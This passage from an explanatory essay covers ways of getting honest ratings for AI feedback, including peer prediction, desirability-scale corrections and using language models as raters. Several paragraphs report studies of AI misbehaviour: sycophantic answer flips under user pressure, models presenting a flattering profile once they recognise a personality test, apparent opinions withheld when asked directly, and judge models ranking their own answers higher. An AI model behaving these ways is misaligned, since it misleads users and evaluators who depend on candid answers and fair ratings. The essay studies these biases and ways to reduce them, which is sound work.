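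Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, consider feedback for aligning AI systems and point out that guarantees of honesty usually assume pay rises in proportion to the score. Real projects often use other rules, such as a bonus for anyone above a threshold, and a rater just below the threshold might then prefer a riskier answer to an honest one. They propose a scheme in which honesty gives raters the best chance of reaching any given score, so it remains the best policy under any rule that pays more for a higher score. Their proof covers judgements with two possible answers.

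Nobody seems to have published a study that used Prelec's truth serum to collect chatbot ratings from people, but researchers have used it on models. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) had a model answer the same true-or-false question many times while a user pressed for one answer. With each response, the model also predicted how its other responses would turn out, and the researchers used the response's truth-serum score as the training reward. The share of answers that flipped under pressure fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. This is a promising way to reduce sycophancy without human ratings, but it provides no evidence about how candid human raters are.

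*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) similarly uses peer prediction to evaluate and train models. Its proof that participants will answer honestly also requires many participants and many experts, who predict the participants' answers.

Developers could use raters' predictions of each other's answers without paying for them. Prelec and colleagues later proposed choosing the answer that is more popular than people expected, even if it isn't the most popular. On questions about state capitals, medical diagnoses and art prices, this "surprisingly popular" method made 21.3% fewer errors than a simple majority vote, according to MIT News. It could help when raters check facts, because knowledgeable raters often realise that others will get a question wrong. It is less suitable for deciding whether a joke is funny, since there is no correct answer.

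### Correcting ratings with a desirability scale

Another approach is to give raters a questionnaire such as Crowne and Marlowe's and adjust their ratings for the result. A typical correction is

corrected rating = rating − b × (rater's scale score − average scale score),

where b is how much ratings rise, on average, with each point on the scale. If high scorers give higher harm ratings, the correction lowers theirs and raises those of low scorers.

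The corrections add up to zero across raters, so they can't change the overall average. If every rater adds 10 points to their harm scores because a supervisor is watching, the corrected scores will still include those 10 points, because the corrections only adjust for differences between raters.

Research on social desirability scales suggests that using them to correct individual ratings may remove good judgement along with bias, so the case for doing this is weak. A scale is more useful for comparing conditions. If the link between scale scores and harm ratings is strong when a reviewer can see the ratings but disappears on an anonymous form, impression management is a likely cause.

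### Comparing ratings with behaviour

The donation experiments detected exaggeration by comparing what people said with what they did when it cost them money. Developers could make a similar comparison by letting raters privately choose which chatbot will help with their own next task. If 52% of raters vote for a cautious chatbot but 60% then choose the direct one for themselves, at least 12% of raters must have voted for the cautious chatbot and chosen the direct one.

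Some raters may have misreported their preference. Others may sincerely think that the public needs a more cautious chatbot than they need themselves, or may have changed their minds. A random half of the raters should therefore vote on which chatbot they would rather use themselves, and the other half on which is better for people in general. If the gap appears only in the second group, misreporting is a less likely explanation.

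Behaviour isn't always a better guide to quality than ratings. People may return to a chatbot because it flatters them or because switching to another is a nuisance, and they may behave differently if the company can see their choices. Asking raters to rate the same output twice is no substitute for behavioural data, because it can't detect a rater who misreports consistently.

Researchers can also use records to check whether a worker used AI to produce a rating. Sehgal and colleagues found AI-assisted submissions in workers' chat histories, and 52.6% of these involved choices, ratings or exact answers. The detector that the platform Prolific offers covers only open-ended questions. Researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions for payment, including all 60 that had a payment decision and came with instructions clearly prohibiting AI. Such submissions were rare overall, but 5% of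 the workers produced 64% of them, so checking workers' records across many studies would catch more than checking answers one at a time.

### Using models as raters

A developer could also openly use a model to do the rating. This avoids human raters' worry about their next assignment and awkwardness in front of an interviewer. But models learn from human writing and human ratings, so they can still reproduce the patterns of social desirability bias.

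In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave several models a 100-item personality questionnaire in batches of different sizes. When GPT-4 saw 20 questions at a time instead of one, its answers moved towards the desirable end of all five traits, by an average of 1.20 human standard deviations. Its neuroticism score, for example, fell from 2.87 to 2.02 on a five-point scale.

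Larger batches probably shifted the answers more because they made the purpose of the questions obvious. After seeing only five questions, GPT-4 could identify them as part of a personality test more than 90% of the time. Telling it about the test had a similar effect on its answers even when it saw only one question. Reversing the statements roughly halved the shift, so a tendency to agree with any statement may explain part of it but not all. These models are now several generations old, but the 2025 models that Okada and colleagues tested could also produce a flattering profile when told to.

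*Hidden Topics* (Chupilkin, 2026) used list experiments to look for opinions that models don't express when asked directly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always said no when asked whether torture, discrimination, mass surveillance or a first nuclear strike can sometimes be justified. But when a statement that one of these can sometimes be justified was added to a list of simple factual claims, it agreed with more statements. Adding a false claim about the sun had no such effect, so the longer list alone doesn't explain the result. GPT-5 showed a clear effect only for surveillance, which it also approved of when asked directly.

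These results show that a model's answer depends on how someone asks, but they don't establish that the models have a hidden opinion comparable to a rater's private judgement. "Can sometimes be justified" is a weak claim, and a model might include it in a count but reject it when asked a blunt yes-or-no question, because its training discourages an unqualified yes.

Answering personality tests and moral questions also differs from rating other people's text. Kotte's audit of three small models is closer to that task. Zephyr was too lenient about offensive tweets, while Mistral and Qwen were too strict about hate speech. Training a model to give acceptable answers could cause either error, since it could steer one model away from ugly labels and another away from answers that seem permissive. The models differed in too many ways for the audit to establish the cause.

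An accurate total can hide such errors. Zephyr labelled 43% of 500 tweets as hate speech, exactly the correct share, but it missed about 68 hateful tweets and wrongly flagged about 68 others.

Changing the prompt didn't reliably help. When the instructions stressed safety and fairness, Mistral's estimate of how many tweets opposed abortion fell from 43.9% to 37.1%, further from the correct 67.5%. Asking Mistral to reason first raised the estimate to 53.9%, but the same instruction made Qwen's estimate worse. Kotte recommends testing a model on 50 to 100 examples with known labels and counting missed cases and false alarms separately.

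Models also favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, models ranked eight unnamed medical answers and, on average, placed their own 1.22 positions higher than the other models did. All eight models showed this bias, including those whose answers ranked among the worst. They did so despite being told not to guess who wrote each answer, and removing the scoring criteria didn't eliminate the bias. Revealing the names slightly reduced it, so the models probably weren't just favouring a known name. They may prefer answers whose style or medical opinions resemble their own.

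A developer can reduce this bias by using judges from several companies and leaving out each judge's ratings of its own answers. Biases the judges share would remain, and to find them the developer has to compare the models' labels with a trusted set of human labels. For hate speech or harm, that set consists of people's opinions, so the raters who produce it need the same protection from social pressure as any other raters.
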